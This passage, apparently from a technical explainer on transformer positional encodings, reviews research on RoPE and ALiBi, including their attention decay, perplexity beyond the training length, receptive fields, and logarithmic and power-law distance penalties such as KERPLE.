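In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) object that the usual demonstrations of decay use constant queries and keys, such as vectors of all ones. These already point the same way, so rotation can only move them out of alignment. When a query and key start out misaligned, rotation can bring them into alignment, and their score then rises with distance.

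They prove that for any query and any chosen distance $r$, some key scores highest when it is exactly $r$ tokens back. This key is a copy of the query with each pair of coordinates rotated in advance by the angle it would cover in $r$ tokens. The positional rotation cancels this added rotation only at distance $r$. With frequencies 1 and 0.01 and $r = 3$, the scores match those in the shifted sinusoidal example, with 2.00 three places back and 0.01 at the current token.

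Barbero and colleagues also consider queries and keys drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Rotating such a vector leaves its distribution unchanged, so the expected score is zero at every distance. When they instead drew one random query and one random key and repeated them throughout a sequence, they still found no clear decay.

Singh and colleagues tested whether a head can single out a particular distance. In their copying task, RoPE and T5's learned bias could both select a token one or two places back. On sequences of 48 tokens, ALiBi reached about 97% accuracy when the target was one place back, but only 11–13% when it was two places back, because the head selected the previous token instead. A penalty that only grows with distance can't favour the second-to-last token over the last one when both have random content. The test used a single head, and a deeper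 ALiBi model could in principle move the information one place per layer.

### How trained models use fast and slow pairs

Barbero and colleagues then examined Gemma 7B, a Google language model with 128 pairs in each query and key. The length of a pair limits how much it can contribute to the score, so they measured the average length at each frequency over ten Shakespeare quotations. In every layer, the slowest pairs were the longest. The fastest pairs, which turn by one radian per token, were prominent mainly in the first and last layers.

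A few heads relied heavily on the fast pairs. In the first layer, one of them put nearly all its weight on the current token and another on the previous token, whatever the words were. Their learned queries and keys closely resembled the construction from the proof. Fast pairs suit this because moving one token in either direction noticeably misaligns the query and key. A single NoPE head can't do this because, if a token occurs twice in a row, both copies have the same key and score, so neither can get more than half the weight.

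These heads have an extreme recency bias, but the model learned it only in those heads. Most of the slow pairs hardly rotate over a few hundred tokens, and Barbero and colleagues suspect that they carry information about meaning. In one head, tokens that followed an apostrophe attended to it, and all others attended to the first token of the text. Llama 3.1 8B showed similar patterns. As a test, the researchers removed the rotation from the slowest quarter of the pairs in 2-billion-parameter models. Perplexity stayed the same or improved very slightly.

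That result fits the idea that slow pairs mostly match content, but *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) disputes the division of pairs into those that track position and those that track meaning. A pair that barely changes from one token to the next can still distinguish the previous sentence from the previous chapter. On this account, slow pairs cover wide ranges coarsely, fast pairs cover short ranges finely, and the training data determines which ones a model uses.

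The same disagreement affects how researchers explain the common practice of raising the base in RoPE's frequency formula from 10,000 to 500,000. The usual explanation is that the higher base makes scores decay more slowly with distance. Barbero and colleagues argue instead that it keeps unwanted rotation from disrupting content matches. Over 128,000 tokens, the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions completes about two turns with a base of 10,000, but only a small fraction of a turn with a base of 500,000.

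### The dispute over long distances

Later papers describe the effect of distance differently. *Beyond Real* (2025) still lists long-range decay among RoPE's properties. *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) defines an "intrinsic distance bias", based on the average score at each distance, and proves under its assumptions that RoPE favours local tokens over those at a certain longer range. Beyond that range, the bias oscillates. *HoPE* (2024) reports that the positional part of attention tends to be U-shaped over distance, and that models benefit more from local decay than from decay across the whole text.

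Much of the apparent contradiction comes from what each analysis assumes about the average query and key. If queries and keys are independent, the average score at a given distance equals the score between the average query and the average key, rotated by that distance. If those averages are zero, as in Barbero and colleagues' random vectors, distance has no effect on the average score. If they point the same way, the average score falls from its peak at distance zero, and if the angle between them is different, the peak can be at another distance.

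Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, examined Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B and found that the keys in a head form a tight cluster away from zero, as do the queries. The two clusters tend to lie on roughly opposite sides of zero, so their averages are neither zero nor aligned. The standard picture of RoPE decay is therefore a poor guide to what any particular head does.

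Even a learned preference for near tokens becomes unreliable at very long distances. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) proved in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that as texts grow, RoPE becomes no more likely to favour a nearer position than a much farther one. A change of position may also reverse which of two keys scores higher.

Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope*, trace both problems to the mix of frequencies. With Llama 3's settings and a text of 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair of dimensions completes over 5,215 turns and the slowest about a hundredth of one. Over such distances, the fast pairs add nearly random noise to the score. If the fast pairs are strong, a query for "country" that prefers "France" to "chair" at one distance may prefer "chair" at another. Weak fast pairs keep the preference stable, but the score then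 hardly changes between neighbouring positions. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there is a text length beyond which a given preference must have one problem or the other.

The theorem concerns one comparison in one head, so a model can still use different heads for the two jobs, as Gemma appears to do. Wu and colleagues changed the balance by rescaling the fast pairs, without retraining, and raised accuracy on some long-text tasks by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

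Changing the base also involves a compromise. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) derives minimum values of the base for a given text length. *Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka and colleagues, 2026) finds that a larger base helps when positions are scaled down to fit the trained range, but hurts when the model processes positions beyond that range.

### Why unseen positions cause failures

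Sinusoidal vectors and RoPE can both be computed at any position, but models that use them fail on texts much longer than $L$. *Length Extrapolation of Transformers* (2023), a survey, traces this finding for sinusoidal vectors to work from 2019. One reason is that training covers only part of each slow wave. With a base of 10,000 and a training length of 512, slightly more than half of the frequencies never complete a cycle during training. Longer texts produce angles, and combinations of angles, that the model has never processed.

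Chi and colleagues trained 12-layer models on scientific papers and measured how strongly each earlier token influenced a prediction, using the gradient of the prediction with respect to that token's input vector. When a sinusoidal model with a training length of 512 predicted token 2,048, the influence jumped at token 512, about 1,500 tokens earlier. In a sinusoidal model with a training length of 128, the jump was at token 128.

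So the training length determined where the jump occurred, even though both models were predicting the same position. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models had overfitted to the position vectors they were trained on, as Press had suggested. Singh and colleagues' head with learned vectors behaved similarly when trained with weight decay, and its preferred position settled near the end of the trained range. In both cases, any preference for near tokens that the model had learned was tied to particular position vectors and did not move with the text.

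RoPE can't fail in quite this way, because position affects its scores only through distance. But Chen and colleagues report that a model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens can't answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence is at position 2,900. The model was trained on distances of 100 tokens, so the likely cause is the tokens more than 2,048 positions back. If their scores are too high, they take weight from the evidence in the softmax.

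To show how this could happen, Chen and colleagues fitted a RoPE score curve to random points at distances up to 2,048. The curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 within that range but could exceed 8,000 beyond it. The cosines never exceed 1, but the fit multiplies them by very large coefficients, and the resulting terms cancel only within the fitted range. The coefficients came from random points, not a trained model, and penalising large coefficients removed the very large values. The example therefore shows only that well-behaved scores up to $L$ do not guarantee well-behaved scores beyond it.

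Wertheimer and colleagues describe a less extreme failure in trained models. Keys and queries cluster on opposite sides of zero, so most scores are negative. The first token has an unusually short key, so its score is close to zero and therefore higher than the others. This makes it an attention sink, a token that draws large attention weight whatever its content, and a head can attend to it when nothing in the text is relevant. Beyond the training length, RoPE's rotations spread the clusters until they overlap. Unrelated keys then get high scores, and the sink stops working.

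The table compares these three encodings with T5's bias, ALiBi and NoPE.

| Encoding | Fixed or learned | Where it acts | Forces decay with distance | Defined beyond L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | Learned | Token vectors, before the first layer | No | No |
| Sinusoidal vectors | Fixed | Token vectors, before the first layer | No | Yes |
| RoPE | Fixed | Queries and keys, every layer | No | Yes |
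| T5's bias | Learned | Attention scores, every layer | No | Yes, with one shared value for all distances beyond 128 |
| ALiBi | Fixed | Attention scores, every layer | Yes | Yes |
| NoPE | Neither | Causal mask only, every layer | No | Yes, since it has no position values |

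## Perplexity beyond the training length, and why it stays flat

When Press and colleagues lengthened the test text to 30 times the training length, perplexity fell slightly with ALiBi but rose twentyfold with sinusoidal vectors. In an appendix, they attribute the fall mainly to how they measured perplexity. When every prediction has a full window of earlier text, ALiBi's perplexity stays flat or rises slightly as the test text gets longer.

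### The 2021 experiments

Press and colleagues took an existing language model with 247 million parameters, 16 layers and 8 heads per layer. They trained it for 205 passes through WikiText-103, which contains about 103 million tokens. Between versions they changed only the positional encoding and the training length, and kept even the random seed the same. To test a model at a given length, they cut the validation text into separate pieces of that length, a procedure known as nonoverlapping evaluation. For models trained on 512 tokens, it gave these perplexities:

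| Tokens per piece | Sinusoidal | RoPE | T5's bias | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20.05 | 20.07 | 19.65 | 19.73 |
| 712 | 24.86 | 19.79 | 19.10 | 19.14 |
| 1,112 | 50.36 | 22.01 | 18.77 | 18.68 |
| 3,512 | 178.97 | 35.54 | 22.91 | 18.40 |
| 12,512 | 373.17 | 69.70 | 64.94 | 18.31 |
| 15,512 | 406.01 | 79.25 | out of memory | 18.31 |

The sinusoidal model improved for about 20 tokens past its training length, held steady until about 50 and then got worse. RoPE performed best at 712 tokens and T5's bias at 1,112. ALiBi never got noticeably worse, but nearly all of its improvement came by 1,512 tokens, where its perplexity was 18.52. Extending the input by another 14,000 tokens lowered perplexity by only 0.21.

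*Train Short, Test Long* compares models trained on different lengths of text. An ALiBi model trained on 512 tokens and tested on 3,072 reached a perplexity of 18.40, while a sinusoidal model trained and tested on 3,072 reached 18.67, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The ALiBi model trained 1.84 times as fast. Training on longer texts still lowered perplexity. At the same test length, ALiBi reached 17.96 when trained on 1,024 tokens and 17.60 when trained on 3,072.

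The pattern was similar on a collection of books. The perplexity of the ALiBi model trained on 512-token sequences fell from 14.29 at its training length to 13.55 at 3,072 tokens. When trained on 3,072-token sequences, the sinusoidal model had a perplexity of 14.46 and the ALiBi model 13.15.

Press and colleagues then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 461 gigabytes of text. At this scale, ALiBi had no advantage over sinusoidal vectors when both were trained and tested on the same length. Its perplexity was 9.16 against 9.15 at 1,024 tokens, and 8.84 against 8.83 at 2,048 tokens. Press and colleagues suggest that a built-in preference for recent tokens helps most when training data are scarce.

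The large ALiBi models did best at about twice their training length. The one trained on 512 tokens had a perplexity of 9.79 at 512 tokens, 9.30 at 1,024 and 9.54 at 2,048. At the same three lengths, the sinusoidal model trained on 512 tokens had perplexities of 9.71, 37.05 and 105.42. One explanation in the paper is that at twice the training length, half of the predictions are still at positions that occurred in training, and at longer lengths fewer than half are.

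Training on shorter sequences saved less here than on WikiText-103. Given equal training time, an ALiBi model trained on 1,024 tokens had a perplexity of 8.92 on 2,048-token texts, and a sinusoidal model trained on 2,048 had 9.01. But the sinusoidal model had completed only 44,200 of its 50,000 updates by then, and it reached 8.83 after all 50,000. The ALiBi model therefore used 11% less memory and trained somewhat faster, but its perplexity was about 0.09 higher than that of the fully trained sinusoidal model.

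### The early token curse

Predictions near the start of each piece have little context and raise the average perplexity, which Press and colleagues call the early token curse. The share of predictions with 100 tokens of context or fewer falls from 10% in pieces of 1,000 tokens to 5% in pieces of 2,000. A model that can process longer pieces will therefore get a lower perplexity even if it doesn't use the additional distance.

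To separate the two effects, "Train Short, Test Long" repeats the test with a sliding window. The model reads a fixed-length window, which then moves forward by a number of tokens called the stride. Only the tokens new to the window count towards the score. With a stride of 1, every prediction after the first window has the fullest context the window length allows. This takes one pass of the model per token, which is too slow for ordinary use but suitable for a check.

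The table compares the two procedures for the ALiBi model trained on 512 tokens. Its last row is a calculation, explained below.

| Test length | 512 | 1,024 | 1,536 | 2,048 | 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonoverlapping pieces | 19.73 | 18.81 | 18.50 | 18.48 | 18.40 |
| Sliding window, stride 1 | 17.98 | 17.92 | 18.20 | 18.28 | 18.30 |
| Nonoverlapping, if nothing beyond 512 tokens counted | 19.73 | 18.83 | 18.55 | 18.40 | 18.26 |

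When every prediction has a full window of context, perplexity hardly changes with window length and is lowest at 512 and 1,024 tokens. Press and colleagues conclude that ALiBi may not be using any context longer than its training length, and that the gains in their main tables came from making fewer predictions with little context.

The last row tests whether that explanation is large enough. Suppose a model gains nothing from tokens more than 512 places back. In a piece of $N$ tokens, the first 512 predictions then have the same average quality as in a 512-token piece, where the perplexity is 19.73. All later predictions have the quality of a full 512-token window, where it is 17.98. Perplexity averages logarithms, so

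$$\ln \text{PPL}(N) = \frac{512}{N}\ln 19.73 + \left(1-\frac{512}{N}\right)\ln 17.98$$

The formula's result is within 0.15 of the measured value at every length in the table. At 15,512 tokens, the formula gives 18.04 and the measured value is 18.31, so the real model did slightly worse than one that ignored everything beyond 512 tokens.

Perplexity still rose with the other encodings when the models had full windows. For the sinusoidal model trained on 512 tokens, it rose from 18.35 to 204 at 1,024 tokens and 360 at 3,072. With T5's bias, it rose from 17.92 at 512 tokens to 30.77 at 3,072, although the paper describes T5's bias as relatively flat under this test. Only the T5 model trained on 1,024 tokens comes close to that description, rising from 17.65 to 18.51 at twice its training length and 20.66 at three times.

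The sliding window also reverses the comparison behind the paper's title. With windows of 3,072 tokens and a stride of 512, the sinusoidal model trained on 3,072 tokens had a perplexity of 17.95, better than the 18.30 of the ALiBi model trained on 512. ALiBi was still better at equal training length, with a perplexity of 16.97 when trained on 3,072 tokens.

ALiBi remains useful for evaluating and generating text with less computation. A sinusoidal model trained on 512-token sequences has to process a long document either in short pieces, with poor predictions at the start of each, or in overlapping windows, which is slow. An ALiBi model can process the document in one pass, with perplexity close to that of sliding-window evaluation.

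### Measuring the same tokens with more context

Chi and colleagues avoided the early token curse in a different way. They took 1,000 text segments and scored only the last token of each, varying how many of the preceding tokens the model received. Because the predicted tokens were the same at every length, any change in perplexity had to come from the added context. Their models had 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 162 million parameters, with a training length of 512 tokens.

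Each model was trained five times on three collections. Between 512 and 2,048 tokens, ALiBi's average perplexity rose from 5.25 to 5.58 on scientific papers, from 2.83 to 3.01 on computer code, and from 22.8 to 23.5 on web pages. From 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, none of the three figures changed.

Chi and colleagues concluded that ALiBi "does not in fact extrapolate", because perplexity increased when it should have stayed level or fallen. Press and colleagues had required only that a model continue to perform well on longer inputs. A rise of 3% to 6% fails the first requirement but arguably meets the second, especially compared with RoPE, whose perplexity on the scientific papers went from 5.25 to 111. The two groups' measurements differ less than their conclusions, since Press and colleagues' own model got 1.8% worse between 512 and 3,072 tokens in the sliding-window test.

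ALiBi's formula largely accounts for the shape of the curve. If content scores are equal, a head with slope $m$ places a share $e^{-mk}$ of its weight more than $k$ tokens back in a very long text. At 512 tokens, this share is 13.5% for the gentlest slope, 1/256, 1.8% for 1/128, and 0.03% for 1/64. Text beyond the training length therefore affects the gentlest heads and hardly any others. At 2,048 tokens, even the gentlest head has only 0.03% of its weight farther back, so additional text changes almost nothing. Real content scores blur these limits, but the curve's levelling off by 2,048 tokens is consistent with this calculation.

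In this sense ALiBi is a soft window, with a different width in each head. In *Wavelet-based Positional Representation for Long Context*, Oka, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) marked every attention weight of at least 0.001 while a trained ALiBi model read 1,012 tokens. The marked weights formed a band along the current position that was wider for gentler slopes. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (Bianchessi, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion by treating the distance penalty as a probability distribution over positions and proving that the weight on a token goes to zero as its distance grows.

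A soft window also lets a model discard old tokens during generation with little effect on perplexity. Normally, the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the text. Chi and colleagues kept only the latest 2,048 tokens in the cache and generated texts of up to 16,384 tokens. ALiBi's perplexity on scientific papers was 5.59, compared with 5.58 when every token was kept, and it was unchanged on code and web pages. With this limit, the computation needed for each new token stops growing once the text is longer than the cache.

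### Changing the slopes

If ALiBi works because it acts as a window, changing the slopes should change how well it handles long texts. Chi and colleagues first multiplied all the slopes by the same factor, so the slopes still differed between heads. In a second experiment, they gave every head the same slope. The figures are perplexities on scientific papers, from models trained on sequences of 512 tokens.

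| Slopes | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.57 | 5.64 | 5.94 | 5.95 |
| 8 times steeper | 5.76 | 7.15 | 7.15 | 7.15 |
| 4 times gentler | 5.50 | 5.31 | 5.89 | 5.92 |
| 64 times gentler | 5.70 | 55.4 | 94.4 | 96.0 |
| 1 in every head | 9.45 | 9.20 | 9.21 | 9.21 |
| 1/4 in every head | 6.65 | 7.01 | 7.08 | 7.08 |
| 1/16 in every head | 5.85 | 8.66 | 8.66 | 8.66 |
| 1/64 in every head | 5.60 | 25.4 | 31.7 | 31.8 |

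Varying the slopes between heads was not enough, because the model with slopes 64 times gentler had as much variety as the standard one and still failed. A slope of 1 in every head keeps perplexity steady as the input gets longer, but the model is poor because each head can use only the last few tokens. A slope of 1/64 in every head gives a model that is good at 512 tokens but useless at 1,024.

Giving heads different slopes helps a model avoid that choice. At 8,192 tokens, the standard set of slopes reached a perplexity of 5.95, better than any single slope shared by all heads in the experiment, and at 512 tokens it was about as good as the best of them.

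Two rows don't fit a simple rule that steeper slopes work better on long texts. Making the standard slopes eight times steeper produced a larger rise in perplexity, from 5.76 to 7.15. With slopes four times gentler, perplexity fell at 1,024 tokens before rising again, so that model benefited somewhat from text beyond its training length. On web pages, the first result held but the second did not, as perplexity went from 19.5 to 19.6.

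Some of the figures for very gentle slopes may be unreliable. The published perplexities for slopes 64 times gentler, slopes 256 times gentler and a uniform slope of 1/256 are identical at every length and on both collections. Three different settings are very unlikely to give the same results by chance, so a copying error or an undocumented limit on the slopes seems likely. The uniform slope of 1/64 also fails, so the evidence that gentle slopes fail doesn't depend on these rows.

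### Hard windows and the receptive field

A third experiment replaced the penalty with a hard window, so each token could attend only to the latest $w$ tokens, itself included. The window size and the number of layers then determine the farthest token that could affect a prediction. In the top layer, a token draws on the last $w$ tokens, each of which drew on $w$ tokens in the layer below, and so on. With $R$ layers the reach is about $wR$ tokens, which Chi and colleagues call the theoretical receptive field.

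If a model's theoretical receptive field is shorter than the training length, every prediction in a long text depends on a stretch no longer than those in training, and earlier tokens have no effect. Its results must therefore stay steady at any length. With 12 layers and a training length of 512 tokens, this guarantee holds for attention windows of up to 42 tokens.

In fact windows of up to 100 tokens gave steady results, although their theoretical reach is 1,200. Chi and colleagues suspected that the models were not using all of it, and developed a measure of how much they did use. It starts from the gradient $g_n$ of the prediction with respect to the input vector of token $n$, the same quantity that exposed the jump in sinusoidal models. Dividing the length of each gradient by the total turns the lengths into shares, and adding up the shares from the latest token backwards gives the cumulative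 normalized gradient. For the last $k$ tokens of a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$C_k = \frac{\sum_{n=N-k+1}^{N}\lVert g_n\rVert}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert g_n\rVert}$$

The empirical receptive field is the smallest $k$ for which $C_k$ exceeds 0.99. Suppose a text has four tokens whose gradients have lengths 6, 3, 0.95 and 0.05, from latest to earliest. Their shares are 60%, 30%, 9.5% and 0.5%. The latest three tokens account for 99.5% of the total, so the receptive field is three tokens.

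The next table gives both fields and the perplexities on scientific papers for the windowed models. Chi and colleagues measured the gradients while the models predicted token 2,048.

| Window | Theoretical field | Empirical field | Perplexity at 512 | At 1,024 | At 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 480 | under 512 | 8.27 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| 80 | 960 | under 512 | 7.28 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| 100 | 1,200 | under 512 | 7.04 | 7.02 | 7.02 |
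| 120 | 1,440 | 768 | 6.77 | 8.90 | 8.90 |
| 160 | 1,920 | 1,024 | 6.41 | 67.4 | 67.5 |
| 320 | 3,840 | 1,536 | 6.04 | 178 | 202 |

Perplexity stays flat in every model whose empirical field fits within 512 tokens and rises in every model with a longer field. But the widest window that keeps perplexity flat has a perplexity of 7.02 at 8,192 tokens, while standard ALiBi has 5.95 even after its rise.

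If the models failed because training did not cover the receptive field, training on longer texts should repair them. Chi and colleagues tried this with two failed models. For the model with a window of 160, raising the training length to 1,024 lowered perplexity to 6.2, and it stayed there from 2,048 tokens to 8,192. For the model with slopes 64 times gentler, they raised the training length to 2,048. Perplexity was then 4.4 at 2,048 tokens and 6.2 at both 4,096 and 8,192, where the original model had 96.

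Chi and colleagues describe both repaired models as stable, which is fair for the windowed model but less so for the ALiBi model. The ALiBi model's perplexity no longer explodes, but it still rises by about 40% once the text exceeds the training length, and it ends up slightly worse than that of a model with the standard slopes trained on only 512 tokens.

The measure works less neatly for ALiBi than for hard windows. The model with slopes eight times steeper had a receptive field of 768 tokens, which fits the finding that its curve levelled off by 1,024. All the other ALiBi models, including the standard one, had a field of 2,048 tokens, the whole text available. By the 99% criterion they should all have failed, but the results varied widely, with perplexity rising to 5.95 in one model and 96 in another. The difference lies in how much of the gradient falls beyond 512 tokens, which a single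 threshold doesn't measure. Chi and colleagues therefore say only that training covers most of ALiBi's receptive field.

They also don't explain why a windowed model should fail at all, since no head attends over a distance it didn't see in training. One possible reason is that these models have no positional encoding apart from the window, and may have learned to infer positions from the start of the text by passing information forward layer by layer, as NoPE decoders can in principle. With a window of 160 tokens, information from the first token can reach token 512 in four layers. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the inferred positions would then go far beyond the range seen in training. With a window of 40, the first token cannot influence token 512 even after 12 layers, so a model could not learn to rely on it to infer position there.

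Two other encodings, Sandwich and KERPLE, have penalties that level off with distance. In the same fixed-token test, their perplexity fell somewhat as inputs grew past the training length. Models of this size can therefore use distant text, and those with ALiBi fail to do so because of its penalty.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Oka and colleagues repeated the original WikiText-103 experiment with Press's published code. With a training length of 512, ALiBi's perplexity fell from 19.69 at 512 tokens to 18.42 at 1,512 and 18.41 at 2,512, almost exactly matching the 2021 curve. When they cut the same long texts into 512-token pieces, perplexity stayed at about 19.65. They attribute the lower perplexity to the longer context, but their comparison, like the original one, can't show whether the model uses distant text or is just less affected by the early token curse.

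In their rerun, RoPE's perplexity at 2,512 tokens was 93.94, much worse than the 31.58 Press and colleagues found in 2021. NoPE, which the 2021 paper did not test, stayed at about 21.5 up to 1,512 tokens and then jumped to 48.48 at 2,512.

Racioppo (2026) made a more informative comparison in *Dynamical Kernel Attention* by adding a hard window to RoPE. The models were small, with 6 layers and 19.4 million parameters, and each figure comes from a single training run. Racioppo trained all of them on 512-token texts from WikiText-103 and tested them on nonoverlapping pieces.

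| Tokens per piece | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 27.93 | 40.55 | 100.63 | 202.36 | 305.69 |
| RoPE, latest 512 tokens only | 27.93 | 26.79 | 26.18 | 26.07 | 25.67 |
| ALiBi | 28.63 | 27.33 | 26.57 | 26.41 | 25.99 |

The second row uses the same trained model as the first, except that Racioppo stopped each head from attending more than 512 tokens back at test time. This removed RoPE's failure and gave a lower perplexity than ALiBi at every length. A flat or falling curve on this test is therefore no evidence of a special ability to handle long texts, since a model can produce one by ignoring distant tokens. Bianchessi and colleagues make the same objection to perplexity in general, noting that purely local attention can achieve low values.

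The result also limits what we can conclude from Chi and colleagues' windows. Six layers with a window of 512 have a theoretical reach of 3,072 tokens, six times the training length, and the model still performed well. Racioppo did not measure the model's empirical receptive field, which may have been much shorter. The model also used RoPE to encode order within the window, so it had less need to infer positions from the start of the text.

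Racioppo also found that, for positions 512 to 4,096, the same ALiBi model had 1.4% lower perplexity with full context than with a 512-token window in each head. This slightly revises the 2021 conclusion that text beyond the training length brought no gain. The results aren't directly comparable, however, because Press and colleagues limited the whole text to 512 tokens, while Racioppo limited each head and still let information travel farther through the layers.

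In the second measurement, the number of tokens each ALiBi head kept depended on its slope. Perplexity rose only from 22.03 with the full cache to 22.13 with an average of 321 tokens per head, about a tenth of the full cache. Distant text therefore helped this model slightly, but most heads did not need it.

Hard windows have since been used in models that mix kinds of attention. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) examines models in which some layers use RoPE and others have no positional encoding (NoPE). On texts beyond the training length, it restricts the RoPE layers to a window of about 4,000 tokens and lets the NoPE layers attend to the whole text. The same restriction clearly improved hybrids whose other layers use gated linear attention, which needs less compute and in which older information fades through repeated multiplication. In both designs, the layers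 sensitive to distance handle only distances no longer than those in training, while other layers handle the distant text. ALiBi applies a similar but softer limit to every layer.

In at least one recent test, ALiBi's perplexity did not stay flat. In *Towards Infinite Length Extrapolation*, Vetcha (2026) trained models with 30 million parameters on simple children's stories, using training lengths of 64, 128 and 256 tokens. ALiBi's perplexity climbed steeply soon after the training length, as RoPE's did. Press and colleagues had found the opposite on Wikipedia. With a training length of 64, their model's perplexity fell from 28.46 at 64 tokens to 21.53 at 3,072.

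There are reasons to give Vetcha's result less weight. It appears only in plots. The test stories average about 180 words, so a prompt of 16,384 tokens must contain dozens of unrelated stories. The paper also describes the slopes as "layer-wise", and if the code assigned one slope to each layer, the model was not standard ALiBi.

Results from larger models are harder to dismiss. Schröder and colleagues tested three released ALiBi models with a training length of 2,048 tokens: BLOOM with 560 million parameters, and Falcon-RW and MPT with 7 billion each. They used 32,000 web documents, spread evenly over lengths up to 8,192 tokens. Perplexity rose very slowly at first, then spiked from about 1.5 times the training length.

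The window account does not predict this. The gentlest slope in all three models is 1/256, so if content scores were equal, no head would put more than 0.03% of its weight beyond 2,048 tokens. Strong content matches could shift weight farther back, and 7-billion-parameter models may produce stronger matches than the small models used in most of these experiments. Schröder and colleagues also considered a numerical fault that sets very small weights to exactly zero, but found no apparent correlation between its extent and perplexity. They could not determine what caused the spikes.

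## Penalties that flatten with distance

ALiBi's linear penalty leaves almost no weight for text several thousand tokens back unless the content match is very strong. Several other encodings use penalties that rise quickly at first and then level off. Individual nearby tokens still get the most weight, but distant tokens keep enough combined weight to affect a prediction.

### From exponential decay to a power law

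The simplest penalty of this kind is logarithmic. At distance $d$ it subtracts $r_1 \ln(1 + r_2 d)$ from the attention score, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are positive numbers. If all content scores are equal, a token's unnormalised weight is then

$$e^{-r_1 \ln(1+r_2 d)} = (1+r_2 d)^{-r_1}$$

With a logarithmic penalty, a token's weight decays as a power law of distance, so it has no fixed half-life. Each doubling of a long distance multiplies the weight by about 0.56 when $r_1 = 0.825$, whereas ALiBi's gentlest head halves the weight every 177 tokens. The parameter $r_2$ sets where the decay begins, since the weight hardly changes until the distance $d$ approaches $1/r_2$. The table uses $r_2 = 1$.

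| Distance | ALiBi, m = 1/256 | Logarithmic, r₁ = 0.825 | Logarithmic, r₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.022 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.0033 | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.0005 | about 10⁻⁸ |

The logarithmic penalty with $r_1 = 0.825$ is larger than that of ALiBi's gentlest head up to a distance of about 1,550 tokens, and smaller beyond it. It favours the last few tokens much more strongly, but a good content match can easily offset the penalty on a token 10,000 places back.

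### When the weight drains into the distance

A small weight per token can still add up, because a long text has so many distant tokens. With $r_2 = 1$, the unnormalised weights in a text of $N$ tokens sum to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} n^{-r_1} \approx \text{constant} + \frac{N^{1-r_1}}{1-r_1} \qquad (r_1 \neq 1)$$

If $r_1$ is above 1, the last term shrinks towards zero and the total approaches a limit, so the most recent tokens keep a fixed share of the weight however long the text becomes. If $r_1$ is below 1, the total grows without limit and the recent tokens' share falls towards zero. If $r_1$ is exactly 1, the total grows like $\ln N$, so their share still falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. The threshold is $r_1 = 1$ whatever the value of $r_2$.

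These are the shares held by the latest 512 tokens when content scores are equal:

| Text length | No penalty | r₁ = 0.825 | r₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 25% | 72% | 99.9% |
| 8,192 | 6% | 53% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 32% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 20% | 99.9% |

In *Exploring Transformer Extrapolation*, Qin, Zhong and Deng (2023) proved a theorem about this boundary. They assume that query, key and value vectors have bounded length, so content can multiply a weight only by a limited factor. If the position factors have a finite sum, attention over the whole text can be approximated as closely as desired by attention over a wide enough window of recent tokens. They conclude that any encoding that meets this condition is guaranteed to handle longer texts.

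A convergent sum isn't enough for a model to extrapolate, because the window may be wider than the training length. ALiBi's sum converges for every positive slope, yet perplexity exploded in the experiment with very gentle slopes. Convergence isn't necessary either. Qin and colleagues count KERPLE and Sandwich, two encodings with logarithmic decay, among those whose sums converge, but the sum diverges for a head with an exponent of 0.825.

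Under a power law with $r_1 = 2$, the most recent 60 or so tokens hold 99% of the weight, but it takes about 6,100 to hold 99.99%. For the ALiBi head with the weakest distance penalty, it takes about 1,180 tokens to hold 99% and 2,360 to hold 99.99%. A power law can therefore be more local than ALiBi at the 99% threshold and less local at 99.99%.

### KERPLE and its kernels

*KERPLE* (2022), by the four researchers who later studied ALiBi's receptive field, proposed the logarithmic penalty along with a second form:

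$$-r_1 \ln(1+r_2 d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -r_1 d^{\,r_2}$$

The network learns $r_1$ and $r_2$ during training. In the power form, $r_2$ can be at most 2, and $r_2 = 1$ gives ALiBi with a learned slope. Values below 1 give a penalty that flattens with distance, though it eventually grows faster than a logarithm. The weights in the power form always have a finite sum, so the share of attention on nearby tokens doesn't shrink toward zero as the context grows.

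Both forms come from a family of functions called conditionally positive definite kernels. The motivation is to keep the attention score an inner product, that is, a dot product between one vector for the query and one for the key. A function of two positions can be an inner product of position vectors only if it is positive definite. This means that for any positions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_n$,

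$$\sum_{a,b} c_a c_b\, k(x_a, x_b) \ge 0$$

A distance penalty fails this test. With slope $m$, two neighbouring tokens each have a value of 0 with themselves and $-m$ with each other, so the coefficients (1, 1) give $-2m$. A conditionally positive definite kernel has to pass only when the coefficients add up to zero, and with (1, −1) the same penalty gives $+2m$.

Adding a large enough constant to every value fixes the remaining cases, and here any constant of at least $m/2$ works. The constant does not change the softmax output, so the model never has to compute it.

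The argument shows which penalties are consistent with treating attention scores as inner products, but not which of them work on long texts. ALiBi's penalty meets this condition at every slope, including the slopes that failed.

### T5's buckets as a rough logarithm

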